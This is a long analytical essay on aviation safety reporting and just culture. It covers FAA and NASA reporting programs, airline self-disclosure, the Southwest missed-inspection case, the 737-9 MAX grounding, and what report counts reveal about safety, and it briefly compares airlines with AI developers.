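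The protection also has limits. The preamble leaves national criminal law in place and allows injured people to sue, although member states may extend the ban on using reports to civil and criminal cases. It also states that a safety culture should not prevent action "where necessary to maintain or improve the level of aviation safety". An authority can therefore ground an aircraft without punishing the mechanic who reported a bad repair.

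### An ASAP report goes to committee

In the United States, an airline, the FAA and usually a union can draw the line for the airline's employees in a signed agreement. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) contains a template for this agreement. Any party can withdraw at any time, but the terms continue to cover reports already in progress.

Suppose an airline captain misreads an instruction, descends below her assigned altitude and corrects the error before anyone else notices. She reports it to her airline's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The program's manager logs the report and sends it to the event review committee, which has one member from management, one from the union or employee group and one FAA inspector. Since 2018, federal law has required the committee to presume that a report qualifies for the program unless it finds a reason to exclude it.

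The committee can investigate and interview the captain. It decides by consensus, so every member must find the result acceptable, even if some would have preferred another. The members' superiors should not overrule or pressure them. If the members cannot agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides whether to accept it.

If the committee accepts the captain's report, the FAA takes no action against her. The waiver for reports to NASA is less generous, because the FAA may still put a violation on the pilot's record. The committee may require training or counselling, which her personnel file should not mention. If the report casts doubt on her competence, she may have to retrain or take a new test. If it raises a medical problem, the committee immediately tells an FAA doctor. She loses the protection if she does not complete the corrective action.

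The committee must exclude reports of reckless or intentional violations, with a narrow exception for pilots who break a rule to deal with an emergency. It also excludes events outside the employee's job and anything that appears to involve what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification. It may exclude an employee who repeats an error that the committee has already addressed through corrective action.

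The captain's report is a "sole-source" report because all the evidence of the event comes from it. The committee cannot reject such a report for being late. If a controller had also seen her descend, lateness could count against her, and the FAA would investigate using the controller's evidence. The FAA would still take no action against her if the committee accepted her report. The airline could discipline her using what it had learned independently, but not what she had written.

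If she had descended on purpose and admitted it, the committee would exclude the report, and the FAA inspector would pass on the date, time, flight number and apparent violation. The FAA could use these details to open its own investigation, but it could not draw further evidence from the report or the committee's interviews. If the report had involved one of the Big Five, both the FAA and the airline could have used all of it as evidence. If she had written only to NASA, the FAA would probably never have heard of the event. ASAP therefore protects an honest error better but can expose somebody who admits to a deliberate violation, even if nobody else witnessed it.

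### Who draws the line?

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in *Just Culture* (2008) that who draws the line matters more than where it lies. Every definition contains words such as "reckless", "obvious" or "reasonable", and somebody has to apply them after the event. A manager who wants to protect the company, a regulator who has faced criticism and a pilot who flies the same route may read the same facts differently. A more precise definition does not remove this problem, because somebody still has to interpret it.

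An ASAP committee is a partial answer, since it includes the employees' side and tries to reach agreement. But the FAA inspector has the final say on violations, and how far employees accept this depends on how much they trust the FAA. Werfelman and Paylor report that in 2006 only 9.3 per cent of staff in the FAA's own air traffic organisation said they trusted FAA management. A union official accused the organisation of practising "a blame and punishment culture", while the FAA's deputy administrator insisted that its safety culture was very strong. The two sides were in a bitter dispute over working conditions, which probably lowered the figure. The controllers had no ASAP of their own at the time.

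Prosecutors and courts are not party to any agreement of this kind. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 was taking off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors still brought a criminal case against the air traffic controllers. Moxon reported in *Flight International* that the court found three controllers "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. Hudson explains that Dutch aviation law allowed prosecution even when nobody was harmed.

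The case supports Dekker's point because a prosecutor could charge the controllers whatever their employer thought of their conduct. It also suggests that people fear trial and conviction as well as punishment. The controllers received no penalty, yet Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, blamed the prosecution for a steep fall in reports from Dutch controllers. A promise to waive fines would not have spared the prosecuted controllers the trial or the verdict.

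Defenders of just culture can accept much of this and still want a clear line. The *Just Culture Toolbox* from ATCEUC, a group of European controllers' unions, describes an atmosphere of trust in which staff report risks even when they are implicated themselves. The unions call the culture "just" because it combines that trust with a refusal to tolerate unacceptable behaviour. Whoever decides which behaviour is unacceptable needs some standard to apply. Without one, employees cannot predict the decision or show that a manager has treated them unfairly. Reason held that an organisation has to negotiate the line before it can expect the trust on which reporting depends.

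This is a good reply where the airline or regulator makes the final decision, since it can agree to be bound by the standard. It is less convincing for criminal courts, which serve other people as well. Hudson accepts that a prosecutor also acts for those who have suffered and makes what happened public. Victims and their families do not sit on review committees, and they may reasonably doubt a line that the industry drew for itself.

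Hudson proposed a joint body in which the aviation sector and the Dutch public prosecution service would have equal weight. It would agree on a list of unacceptable behaviours and revise it as reports came in. Eurocontrol and the European Commission wanted legislation to protect controllers from prosecution, and Denmark's law was cited as a successful example at a workshop they held after the Schiphol case. The 2014 regulation instead leaves criminal law to each country, though it encourages safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance on who may see and use reports. In a review five years after the regulation entered into force, the Commission credited it with more and better reports, but said its provisions on just culture had been especially hard to put into practice.

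## Does leniency toward a disclosing airline keep unsafe aircraft flying?

The FAA asks more of an airline that reports its own violation than of an individual pilot or mechanic who does. To avoid a fine, the airline has to stop the violation at once and fix its cause. If it has missed a safety inspection, it cannot fly the aircraft again until the inspection is done. Leniency should not keep unsafe aircraft flying under these rules, but in 2007 an FAA inspector accepted a disclosure from Southwest Airlines and let it keep flying Boeing 737s that had missed checks for cracks.

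Like an airline, an AI developer owns the systems that a halt would take out of service, so the rules for companies are a closer model for it than the pilots' waiver.

### What an airline must do to avoid a penalty

The FAA's voluntary disclosure program dates from 1992, according to AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, and the agency has kept the basic offer ever since. The current terms are in the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024), which covers airlines, repair stations, flight schools and other companies that hold FAA certificates. The agency accepts a disclosure if it meets five conditions:

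1. The company told the FAA immediately, and no more than 24 hours after detecting the apparent violation, before the FAA learned of it by other means.
2. The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
3. It does not raise a reasonable question about whether the company is qualified to operate.
4. The company acted immediately, and to the FAA's satisfaction, to end the conduct that caused the violation.
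5. The company has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" to prevent a recurrence. The fix needs a schedule that the FAA accepts and must end with an audit by the company of its own work.

The FAA ordinarily rejects a disclosure that a company makes during an inspection, in anticipation of one, or in connection with an accident. Otherwise an airline could stay silent about a violation until just before an inspection. The FAA can make an exception only if it learned of the violation from an employee's ASAP report or during a joint audit that the company had volunteered for. Without these exceptions, an airline could lose its protection because its staff reported honestly or because it agreed to an audit.

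A senior manager at the airline must submit the disclosure or sign a letter supporting it. The FAA principal inspector who oversees the relevant part of the airline's work decides whether to accept it, and the inspector's manager must agree. The airline then has ten business days to send a written report on the causes and the planned fix, or up to 30 days if the plan needs more work. The FAA monitors the repairs. Once the airline has finished its audit, the inspector and the inspector's manager must both agree to close the case. If the airline fails to carry out the fix, the FAA can still reject the disclosure and begin enforcement.

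These terms are stricter than the ones for a pilot who writes to NASA, although a company that meets them gets more in return.

| | Pilot reporting to NASA | Airline disclosing to the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 10 days | 24 hours |
| If the FAA already knows | The pilot can still get the waiver | The FAA normally rejects the disclosure |
| Duty to fix the cause | None | A fix that satisfies the FAA, then a self-audit |
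| Result if the conditions are met | No fine or suspension, but the FAA may record a violation | The FAA takes no action |
| Use of the report if the conditions are not met | The FAA still cannot use it, unless it concerns a crime or an accident | The FAA can use all of it as evidence |

The FAA might use a rejected report as evidence against the airline that filed it, which could discourage airlines from disclosing borderline cases. An airline has a day to decide whether the FAA might call its conduct reckless and reject the report. Federal rules give it some protection from bad publicity by shielding the records from public release, as long as it labels them correctly.

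A company can disclose the same kind of violation more than once. Under a 2012 law, the FAA has to check whether an inspector or the company has already found a violation with the same root causes. The agency then decides case by case and can warn an airline that it won't accept any more disclosures about the same problem.

### Why manufacturers cannot use the program to excuse a missed report

Companies that design or build aircraft have their own disclosure program, set out in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016). It excludes companies that falsify records or miss the deadline for a report under section 21.3 of Title 14, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about certain failures, malfunctions and defects.

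Late reports are probably excluded because a deadline would mean little if a company could miss it and be forgiven for admitting so. Without this exclusion, a manufacturer that learned a part was failing on aircraft in service could wait to see whether anyone else noticed, then disclose its lateness without penalty. Meanwhile, airlines would keep flying aircraft with a defect they didn't know about. The law already entitles the FAA to this report, so the agency doesn't need to offer a waiver in return.

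The exclusion applies to the missed report, and a manufacturer can still seek leniency for the mistake that led to the defect. If it reports a problem with aircraft in service through the usual safety channels and later discovers that its quality checks missed a faulty part, the FAA can still accept a disclosure of that lapse. This gives manufacturers a reason to report the danger first and investigate their own responsibility afterwards.

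Manufacturers also face a stricter test of intent than airlines. An airline's violation counts as intentional only if somebody knew the conduct was prohibited. A manufacturer has to show that its violation resulted from inattention rather than a "purposeful choice". A manufacturer that deliberately changed a process without realising this broke a rule would seem to fail its test, while an airline in the same position might pass its own.

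Manufacturers must also agree to suspend the legal time limit for enforcement from the day they disclose a problem. If a manufacturer never completes the repair, the FAA can still take it to court or fine it, however long they have discussed the fix.

### Grounding an aircraft without blaming anyone

An airworthiness directive is a binding rule that the FAA issues when it finds an unsafe condition likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It may require airlines to inspect or repair those aircraft, or forbid flights until they have done so. The FAA's authority to issue directives comes from its general duty to make the rules needed for safe flight. It does not have to show that anyone broke a rule, so it can still issue a directive after promising not to punish someone.

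On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, came off a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight, and the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The FAA began collecting data on that aircraft and related ones. The next day, it concluded that the model was unsafe and sent owners and operators an emergency directive barring the aircraft from flying until they had been inspected and any necessary repairs made.

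The FAA normally takes public comment before it adopts a rule. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) explains that the agency skipped this step because losing another plug could injure people or cause a crew to lose control of the aircraft. The directive lists 144 affected US-registered aircraft. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) gives 171, which covers aircraft operated by US airlines or in US territory.

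The directive describes the hazard and does not assign fault. Airlines that had done nothing wrong also lost the use of their aircraft. The FAA estimated that an inspection would take up to eight hours and cost up to $680 per aircraft for labour and parts. This excludes the revenue that airlines lost while the aircraft stood idle, which was presumably far larger.

The FAA, rather than the airlines or Boeing, decided when the aircraft could return to service. Boeing proposed inspection instructions, but on 12 January the agency asked for more data before it would approve them (FAA, *For the Safety of American Travelers*, 2024). On 24 January, 18 days after the grounding, it approved a process that each aircraft had to pass before carrying passengers again. The same day, it told Boeing that it would not allow the company to expand MAX production (FAA, 2024). It then pressed Boeing to correct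 its manufacturing problems, having grounded the aircraft before establishing their cause.

The FAA can also act against a particular pilot or company by suspending their certificate with an emergency order. *Aviation Safety* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the process for pilots' medical certificates. The pilot must surrender the certificate immediately, and the suspension lasts until the pilot supplies the missing information and qualifies again. This may be as painful as a punishment, but it ends once the pilot is shown to be fit to fly, however serious the original lapse was.

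### Southwest's missed inspections

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. One person died and many others were injured. The FAA responded by requiring airlines to check older 737s for cracks. By 2007, its directive required airlines to inspect an aircraft every 4,500 flights once it had completed 35,000.

This account of the Southwest case comes mainly from *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the FAA's parent agency, the Department of Transportation. Southwest said it discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed some of these inspections. It told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day. The problem affected 46 aircraft, which Southwest had a duty to ground. The inspector had a duty to make sure it did, but he instead encouraged the airline to make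 a formal disclosure, which would let it avoid a penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March.

Southwest stated at that point that it was complying with the directive, meaning it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. Southwest officials and two other FAA inspectors later contradicted this, reporting that the principal inspector had knowingly let the airline keep flying the aircraft even after the formal disclosure.

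In the eight days after Southwest first told the FAA, the aircraft made 1,451 flights and carried an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several of the planes landed repeatedly at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When the airline did inspect the aircraft, it found cracks in the fuselages of five. According to the directive, such cracks could cause the fuselage to break apart if left unrepaired.

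The DOT Office of Inspector General estimated that aircraft flew in violation of the directive for up to nine months and carried about 6 million passengers. Only about 2 per cent of those passengers flew after the disclosure, so most of the danger came from the missed inspections and the time Southwest and the FAA took to notice them. But the eight days of flights after the disclosure are harder to excuse, because by then both the airline and its regulator knew about the missed inspections.

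By April 2007, the FAA's internal reviews had found that the principal inspector was complicit, but the agency did not begin enforcement action against Southwest until November. Meanwhile, someone complained anonymously about one of the two inspectors who had raised concerns. The complaint was vague and never substantiated, but the FAA removed that inspector from oversight work for five months. His office manager said that, according to the principal inspector, the complaint had come from a Southwest representative. The FAA moved the principal inspector to another office but never fully relieved him of oversight duties.

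In February 2008, the chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure asked the inspector general to investigate. The record of the committee's 3 April hearing, *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), is subtitled "Abuses of Regulatory 'Partnership Programs'". By June, the FAA had proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million, although it had accepted a disclosure that was supposed to spare the airline any penalty. Under today's conditions, the disclosure would not have qualified, because Southwest had not stopped the violation.

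### The same inspector could forgive and ground

The FAA had the power to ground the 46 aircraft, but it had left the decision to the same inspector who handled the airline's disclosure. He could accept and close a disclosure without anyone else's approval. His manager did not know how serious the violation was, because the program did not require a manager to review it.

The inspector also had close ties to the airline. Southwest's regulatory compliance manager had worked for him at the FAA and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. The manager represented Southwest in its dealings with the FAA and ran its airworthiness directive compliance and voluntary disclosures. The DOT Office of Inspector General also saw a wider problem with the FAA's attitude. The agency's customer service initiative, adopted in 2003, treated airlines and other companies as its customers and did not mention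 the flying public.

The FAA had also accepted repeated disclosures from Southwest without making sure that the airline's fixes had solved the underlying problem. Southwest violated four airworthiness directives a total of eight times between December 2006 and the middle of 2008. Five of those violations occurred in 2008, after the FAA had begun enforcement over the missed crack inspections. The inspector general warned of "a pattern of excessive leniency at the expense of effective oversight".

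The case does not show that the FAA would have done better without a disclosure program. The agency had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999, and when Southwest disclosed, the agency had not done 21 key inspections for at least five years. One of the whistleblowers had raised concerns in 2003 and began pressing for a broader review in 2006, without success. Southwest itself discovered that it had missed inspections. If it had kept quiet, the cracked aircraft might have flown for much longer.

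It is less clear that the promise of leniency made Southwest speak up. The airline told the inspector about the problem before he encouraged it to use the program. It may have wanted the waiver all along, or it may have thought it had to tell him.

The inspector general made eight recommendations, and the FAA agreed to carry out six of them in full. On 1 May 2008, it began requiring an FAA manager to sign off before an inspector could accept or close a disclosure, and a senior airline official to sign the disclosure. Both requirements remain in the 2024 circular. The agency also started work on a rule that would make former inspectors wait two years before representing an airline they had overseen.

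The inspector general wanted the FAA to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines so that they would not become too close to the companies they oversaw. The FAA refused, objecting that families would have to move regularly and that rotating the principal inspectors alone would cost $12 million a year. The inspector general also wanted an independent office to investigate safety concerns from FAA employees. The FAA instead offered a new internal reporting system, which the inspector general called "unacceptable" because the existing internal process had already failed. The lack of an independent office was a serious gap, because at Northwest Airlines, too, FAA managers had moved an inspector to office duties after the airline complained about him.

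A separate independent team spent 120 days reviewing the FAA's approach to safety. Its members wrote in AeroSafety World (2008) that they had made 13 recommendations, on subjects including airworthiness directives, voluntary disclosure and the FAA's culture.

A second signature makes it harder for one inspector to do an airline a favour. But a manager cannot tell from a disclosure whether the aircraft are still flying, because under the FAA's current procedure the airline is the one that first confirms it has stopped the violation. Southwest gave the same kind of assurance in 2007. A manager would have discovered that it was false only by checking the airline's flights or listening to the inspectors who knew.

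### The FAA's wider move toward cooperation

In 2015, the FAA extended a similar approach to violations that it discovers itself. Under what it now calls the Compliance Program, inspectors can respond to many violations with a "compliance action", such as counselling, training or a change in procedures, if the person or company is willing and able to comply. The agency still takes enforcement action for intentional or reckless conduct, for unacceptable risks to safety, and when a company fails to complete a promised correction.

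Enforcement actions then fell sharply. The FAA office that oversees airlines and pilots closed 4,998 in the 2012 fiscal year and 881 in 2019, according to the GAO audit. But most of the decline across the agency was in warning letters and other administrative measures, which dropped from more than 6,000 a year to fewer than 2,000. Legal actions, such as fines and suspensions, fell only slightly. The typical fine stayed between $5,000 and $6,000, and the typical suspension grew from 60 days to 90. The FAA had mostly replaced its milder measures with cooperation and went on punishing serious cases much as before.

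Inspectors and companies generally liked the change. FAA officials told the auditors about an airline that had reported many cases of mechanics fitting the wrong parts. An FAA team traced some of these mistakes to an overly complicated parts catalogue and worked with the airline on a solution, and the airline then reported fewer of them. A fine alone would not have simplified the catalogue. However, this drop is weak evidence that mistakes became rarer, because the airline's staff might also have reported less.

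Other cases were closer to what happened in 2007. At one airline, a maintenance provider failed to complete its required inspections for 20 months, even though FAA inspectors had taken compliance actions over the problem. The FAA never took enforcement action, although its own guidance is to do so when a company is unwilling or unable to correct a violation. The inspector general also reported in 2020 that for nearly two years the FAA had let Southwest operate many aircraft that did not comply with weight and balance rules.

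These cases suggest that leniency is riskiest when cooperation has no end date. Inspectors may leave a compliance action open for as long as the company needs to fix the problem. But the FAA generally has only two years from the date of a violation to propose a fine, so it can lose the power to fine the company while waiting for it to cooperate. The manufacturers' agreement to suspend the time limit avoids this. An unsafe aircraft is more urgent, because passengers are exposed to the danger throughout the negotiations, and extending the deadline for a fine does not protect them.

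In 2020, the auditors found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the Compliance Program improved safety and had no plans for an agency-wide evaluation. Nobody was in charge of the program as a whole. Three of the FAA's eight program offices did not intend to evaluate it, and officials at one explained that they had not been told to. FAA officials pointed to the continued fall in fatal accidents, but acknowledged that other factors had contributed.

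The FAA has since acted on all three of GAO's recommendations. In 2021 it set up a council to oversee the program, and by 2022 it was collecting data centrally again. According to GAO's update, in May 2025 the FAA gave the auditors documents showing that it had assessed the program every year for four years. The assessments measure, for example, whether companies correct the violations that they or the FAA discover. GAO was satisfied that the FAA now has a way to judge the program, but did not conclude that the program has made flying safer.

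The policy may also change. Aviation Week's *Will The FAA Reverse Its Compliance Philosophy?*, a column prompted by comments from Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, discusses whether the government will abandon it and expresses hope that it won't. The voluntary disclosure program is no more secure, because its terms, like those of the pilots' waiver, are in a circular that lacks the force of law.

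## Did protection from punishment bring more reports and safer flying?

Reports have risen in several places where aviation authorities protected the people who file them, and fallen in some where that protection broke down. But most of these authorities changed several things at once, and the waiver of punishment may have mattered less than secrecy or the choice of who received the reports. Showing that the reports made flying safer is even harder. They have led authorities to fix particular hazards, but nobody can tell from accident rates how many crashes this prevented. Reports also help only if somebody acts on them. Pilots had been reporting close calls near Washington for years before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there in January 2025.

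### What the waiver added in the 1970s

The clearest American test of immunity is the FAA's near-miss program of 1968 to 1971, which collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity. The FAA ran the program throughout, so a change of agency cannot explain the collapse. This is good evidence that immunity mattered, but Eisenbraun relies on witnesses who were urging Congress to keep the ASRS waiver, and he gives no figures. Pilots may also have resented the broken promise, in which case the collapse would overstate how much a program loses by never offering immunity.

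The tenfold rise in reports when NASA took over is harder to interpret. The figure seems to come from John Leyden, president of the controllers' union, who also wanted to keep the waiver. NASA's planners had prepared for 2,000 reports a year and received more than 5,000. But the FAA had already offered almost the same waiver, and no figures separate the effects of NASA's independence, its firmer promise of anonymity and the unions' endorsement.

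Evidence from other industries gives some support to the idea that independence was important. Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine of these industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and concluded that a single system rarely both teaches safety lessons and holds people accountable. People are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it.

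It is also unclear how many people wrote to NASA because they wanted the waiver. Eisenbraun says that about 3 per cent of reports dealt with FAA enforcement matters and concludes that the other 97 per cent did not involve violations. The 3 per cent figure appears to come from matching reports against incidents that the FAA had asked NASA about. If so, the other reports could include many violations that the FAA never noticed, and the people who sent them may well have wanted protection in case the FAA found out.

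In the 1978 sample, only about 5 per cent of the FAA's queries matched a report, although at that time a report from anyone involved would usually have ended the case. Most people under FAA scrutiny had therefore not used this protection. Some may not have realised that anybody had noticed their error. Others had probably never heard of ASRS, since its advisory committee found in 1979 that too few people other than professional pilots and controllers knew about it. Airline pilots were better informed, which may be partly why the waiver stopped a larger share of the FAA's cases against them.

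A pilot gains most from the waiver when somebody else has probably seen the error, because the FAA needs a source other than the pilot's report to bring a case. Better surveillance should bring in more reports of errors that show up on radar, such as flying at the wrong altitude, but it gives a pilot no extra reason to report a misread checklist that nobody else saw. This pattern would fit Bond's complaint in 1979 that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified. Even then, a pilot can explain in a report why the plane was at the wrong altitude, which radar doesn't show.

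### Growth after the FAA narrowed the waiver

The FAA cut back the waiver in 1979, but the number of reports kept rising. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000 by 1997. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a presentation by the program's director (Hooey, 2021), gives about 100,000 a year and a total of more than 1.8 million since 1976. The starting figure may be too low, since Eisenbraun writes that NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year by 1979, but the growth is large either way.

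Several things besides the waiver could have caused the rise in reports. Air traffic grew, and the program reached more kinds of workers. In the late 1970s, pilots filed 47.5 per cent of reports and controllers 44.5 per cent. By 1997, most reports came from pilots.

The narrower waiver may have increased the number of reports, because each person involved in an incident now had to file one to be protected. Eisenbraun expected this to keep the numbers up but change the character of the reports. Analysts benefit from comparing two accounts of the same event, but the second report doesn't necessarily reveal another hazard.

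The growth shows that a reporting system can thrive without a waiver for everyone involved in an incident. But ASRS has never operated without any waiver, so we can't infer from its growth what would happen if there were none.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark's experience makes it easier to distinguish the effect of secrecy from that of immunity than the American record does. In 1997, the country's freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in its occurrence reports. Operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped giving the authority supplementary information. In 1998, the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by its director of quality and analysis (Christensen, 2007).

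Publicity is the most likely cause of the fall, because the law on punishment had not changed. Prosecutors could use a pilot's report both before and after the disclosure. Some pilots may also have worried that prosecutors would read about them in the newspapers.

Reporting recovered after the 2001 law. Denmark told an international conference in 2003 that reports of flight occurrences had risen by more than 75 per cent. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen's figures show an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. About a quarter of the 2002 reports were about air traffic management, including a type of occurrence that people had not reported before.

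But the law introduced confidentiality, immunity and a duty to report together, and Denmark credited the improvement to the whole package. The duty to report probably explains some of the rise, though perhaps not most of it, because it is hard to enforce when nobody else saw the event. Part of the rise may also have come from regaining the trust that the authority lost in 1997. If flight reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the law took effect, a 75 per cent rise would still have left them an eighth below that level.

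The Dutch evidence is thinner. Eurocontrol blamed the Schiphol prosecution for a steep fall in controllers' reports, but it was also pressing for laws to protect controllers, and the fall is hard to judge without the number of reports. Eurocontrol made a similar argument about Europe as a whole. Flight International reported that an independent study for the organisation had found improvement in every aspect of air traffic management safety except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol attributed these exceptions to the lack of just-culture protection in most European states. The explanation is plausible, and comparing those states with the few that did have such protection would be a good test of it.

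Fear of exposure also affects people at the start of their careers. In *Analysis of the differences in perceptions of safety reporting systems between collegiate aviation students and airline pilots*, Lyle and Siao (2021) surveyed both groups. The students and pilots had witnessed similar numbers of safety problems, but the pilots reported more often, and the students' answers suggested that doubts about confidentiality were one reason. Students also differ from airline pilots in other ways, such as their familiarity with the reporting system, so confidentiality may explain only part of the gap.

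### Why reports cannot measure how often errors occur

Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report 100 of them. The next year they make 800 errors but report 200, because they trust the system more. Someone who saw only the reports could not tell whether errors had fallen or doubled. To work out the number of errors, an analyst would need to know what share of them pilots report, and that requires an independent count.

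Such a count is sometimes possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. The FAA achieves this by combining sources. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent. The same coverage is unlikely for pilots' own mistakes, because a bird strike often leaves physical evidence and seldom embarrasses the pilot.

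The share that people report also varies with the kind of error. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports from European commercial pilots, found that the number of reports depended on whether the pilot had slipped in carrying out a task, made a poor decision or broken a rule. Opportunities to learn were especially scarce for incidents that began with a poor decision. If pilots are more willing to admit a slip than a poor decision, counting their reports will overstate the problem of slips relative to that of poor decisions.

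The reporting system's rules further skew which incidents get reported, since NASA does not want reports of accidents or crimes and people who break rules deliberately cannot earn the waiver. Differences in pilots' experience also skew the reports. In the late 1970s, most reports from private and business flying came from professional crews who flew on instruments, so NASA heard less about amateurs who flew by sight and got caught in bad weather.

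Even a complete record of failures would leave out what people do to keep flights safe. *A Data-Driven Approach to Recognizing and Understanding Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, a NASA paper, points out that the industry collects large amounts of data on errors but lacks data on these actions. A procedure that appears in many error reports may be badly designed, or crews may use it on every flight and nearly always get it right.

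The trend in Denmark's runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway when it should not, is hard to interpret. Private aviation had 23 in 2002, 52 in 2003, and then 31, 18 and 9 in the next three years. The authority had started a safety campaign in autumn 2002, after learning of the problem from reports. The campaign may first have taught pilots to recognise and report incursions, which would explain the jump in 2003, and then to avoid them, which would explain the later fall. This interpretation is reasonable, especially as the total number of Danish reports held up. But the problem was largely confined to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so a drop in training there could also have caused the fall.

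### What accident rates can and cannot show

Airline accidents became rarer during the decades in which non-punitive reporting spread, but over the same period airliners also gained systems that warn of other aircraft, training improved and investigators learned from earlier crashes. The study that Eurocontrol cited found that air traffic service providers had improved their compliance with safety requirements by 15 per cent since 2002, and national authorities by 12 per cent, while incident reporting stayed poor. This shows that compliance can improve without better reporting, although better compliance does not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

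A rate can also fall without any reduction in accidents. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO (2022), recorded a 9.8 per cent drop in the global accident rate for 2021, from 2.14 to 1.93 per million departures. The number of accidents was the same as the year before, but airlines flew more as traffic began to recover from the pandemic.

Major accidents are now so rare that they reveal little about any single safety measure. The collision near Washington was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). For more than 23 years, the record of major accidents would have looked reassuring whether or not the FAA made good use of its safety data. A better test would compare similar airlines or countries that introduced protection at different times and check whether the kinds of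 accident people had been reporting fell faster than other kinds.

The best evidence that reports improve safety is the hazards they led people to fix. In 1979, an ASRS alert prompted a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick when wet. Other alerts led to corrected charts and better runway and taxiway markings.

Eisenbraun also describes a case in which a controller told a pilot leaving Tucson, Arizona, to turn right and stay at 3,500 feet. The pilot knew the area and realised that there was a 3,699-foot mountain nearby. He asked the controller to keep him clear of it and turned left to avoid it, but the controller then gave him a heading straight towards it. The pilot continued without the radar service. NASA recognised the event as part of a pattern and alerted the FAA, which took corrective action.

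A less experienced pilot might have died there, but it is impossible to know. These cases therefore show that reports can remove hazards, but not how many accidents they prevented. Even the ASRS advisory committee, which favoured the program, conceded in 1979 that it had not yet caused significant changes in the organisations in the aviation system.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

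On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted helicopter route. A PSA Airlines regional jet, operating for American Airlines, was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight and would stay clear of it. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board.

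The airspace layout left little room for error. A helicopter flying above the river's eastern shoreline at 200 feet, Route 4's maximum altitude, would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap would shrink if the helicopter flew further out over the water or the jet came in slightly low.

The NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), compares what people had reported about this airspace with what radar and other automatic systems had recorded.

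| What the source counted near the airport | Period | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | About 1.5 |
| Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 65.6 |
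| Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |

The largest figure includes many encounters in which the crews could see each other and kept apart as planned, so it does not mean that pilots concealed hundreds of near misses a month. The 500-foot count is closer to what most people would call a near miss. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, gives that total as 348. On the monthly averages, there were nearly four such encounters for every ASAP report, although the reports covered the whole area around the airport and the encounters covered only two routes. Pilots and controllers also reported close calls through other systems, and counting those reports would narrow the gap somewhat.

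Something other than fear of punishment may explain why so few pilots reported. Some did not know how close they had come to another aircraft. PSA required a report only when an airliner's collision-avoidance system had told the pilots to climb or descend, and the system does not do that below 900 feet.

Early news coverage did not clearly separate voluntary reports from automatic records. In March 2025, FlightGlobal put the number of close-proximity events at 15,214 and quoted Homendy as saying that the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system". The final report gives an average of 390 a month over the same 39 months, which adds up to almost exactly that total, but its data came from an FAA system that detects encounters automatically. Anyone who took the figure for a count of voluntary reports would greatly overestimate how often pilots reported these events.

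Even so, the reports that did arrive described the right dangers. Pilots and controllers wrote about complex airspace, poor communication, helicopters above their recommended altitudes, and one controller handling both helicopters and airplanes. In 2015, ASRS received a report of a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to land on runway 33, the same manoeuvre the PSA crew was completing when they died.

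After a near miss with a military helicopter in 2013, the airport's control tower set up a working group on helicopters. There is some evidence that tower staff used safety reports to identify dangerous spots, including the place where the collision later happened, and proposed changes to the helicopter charts. The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control, resisted these efforts, and they achieved little.

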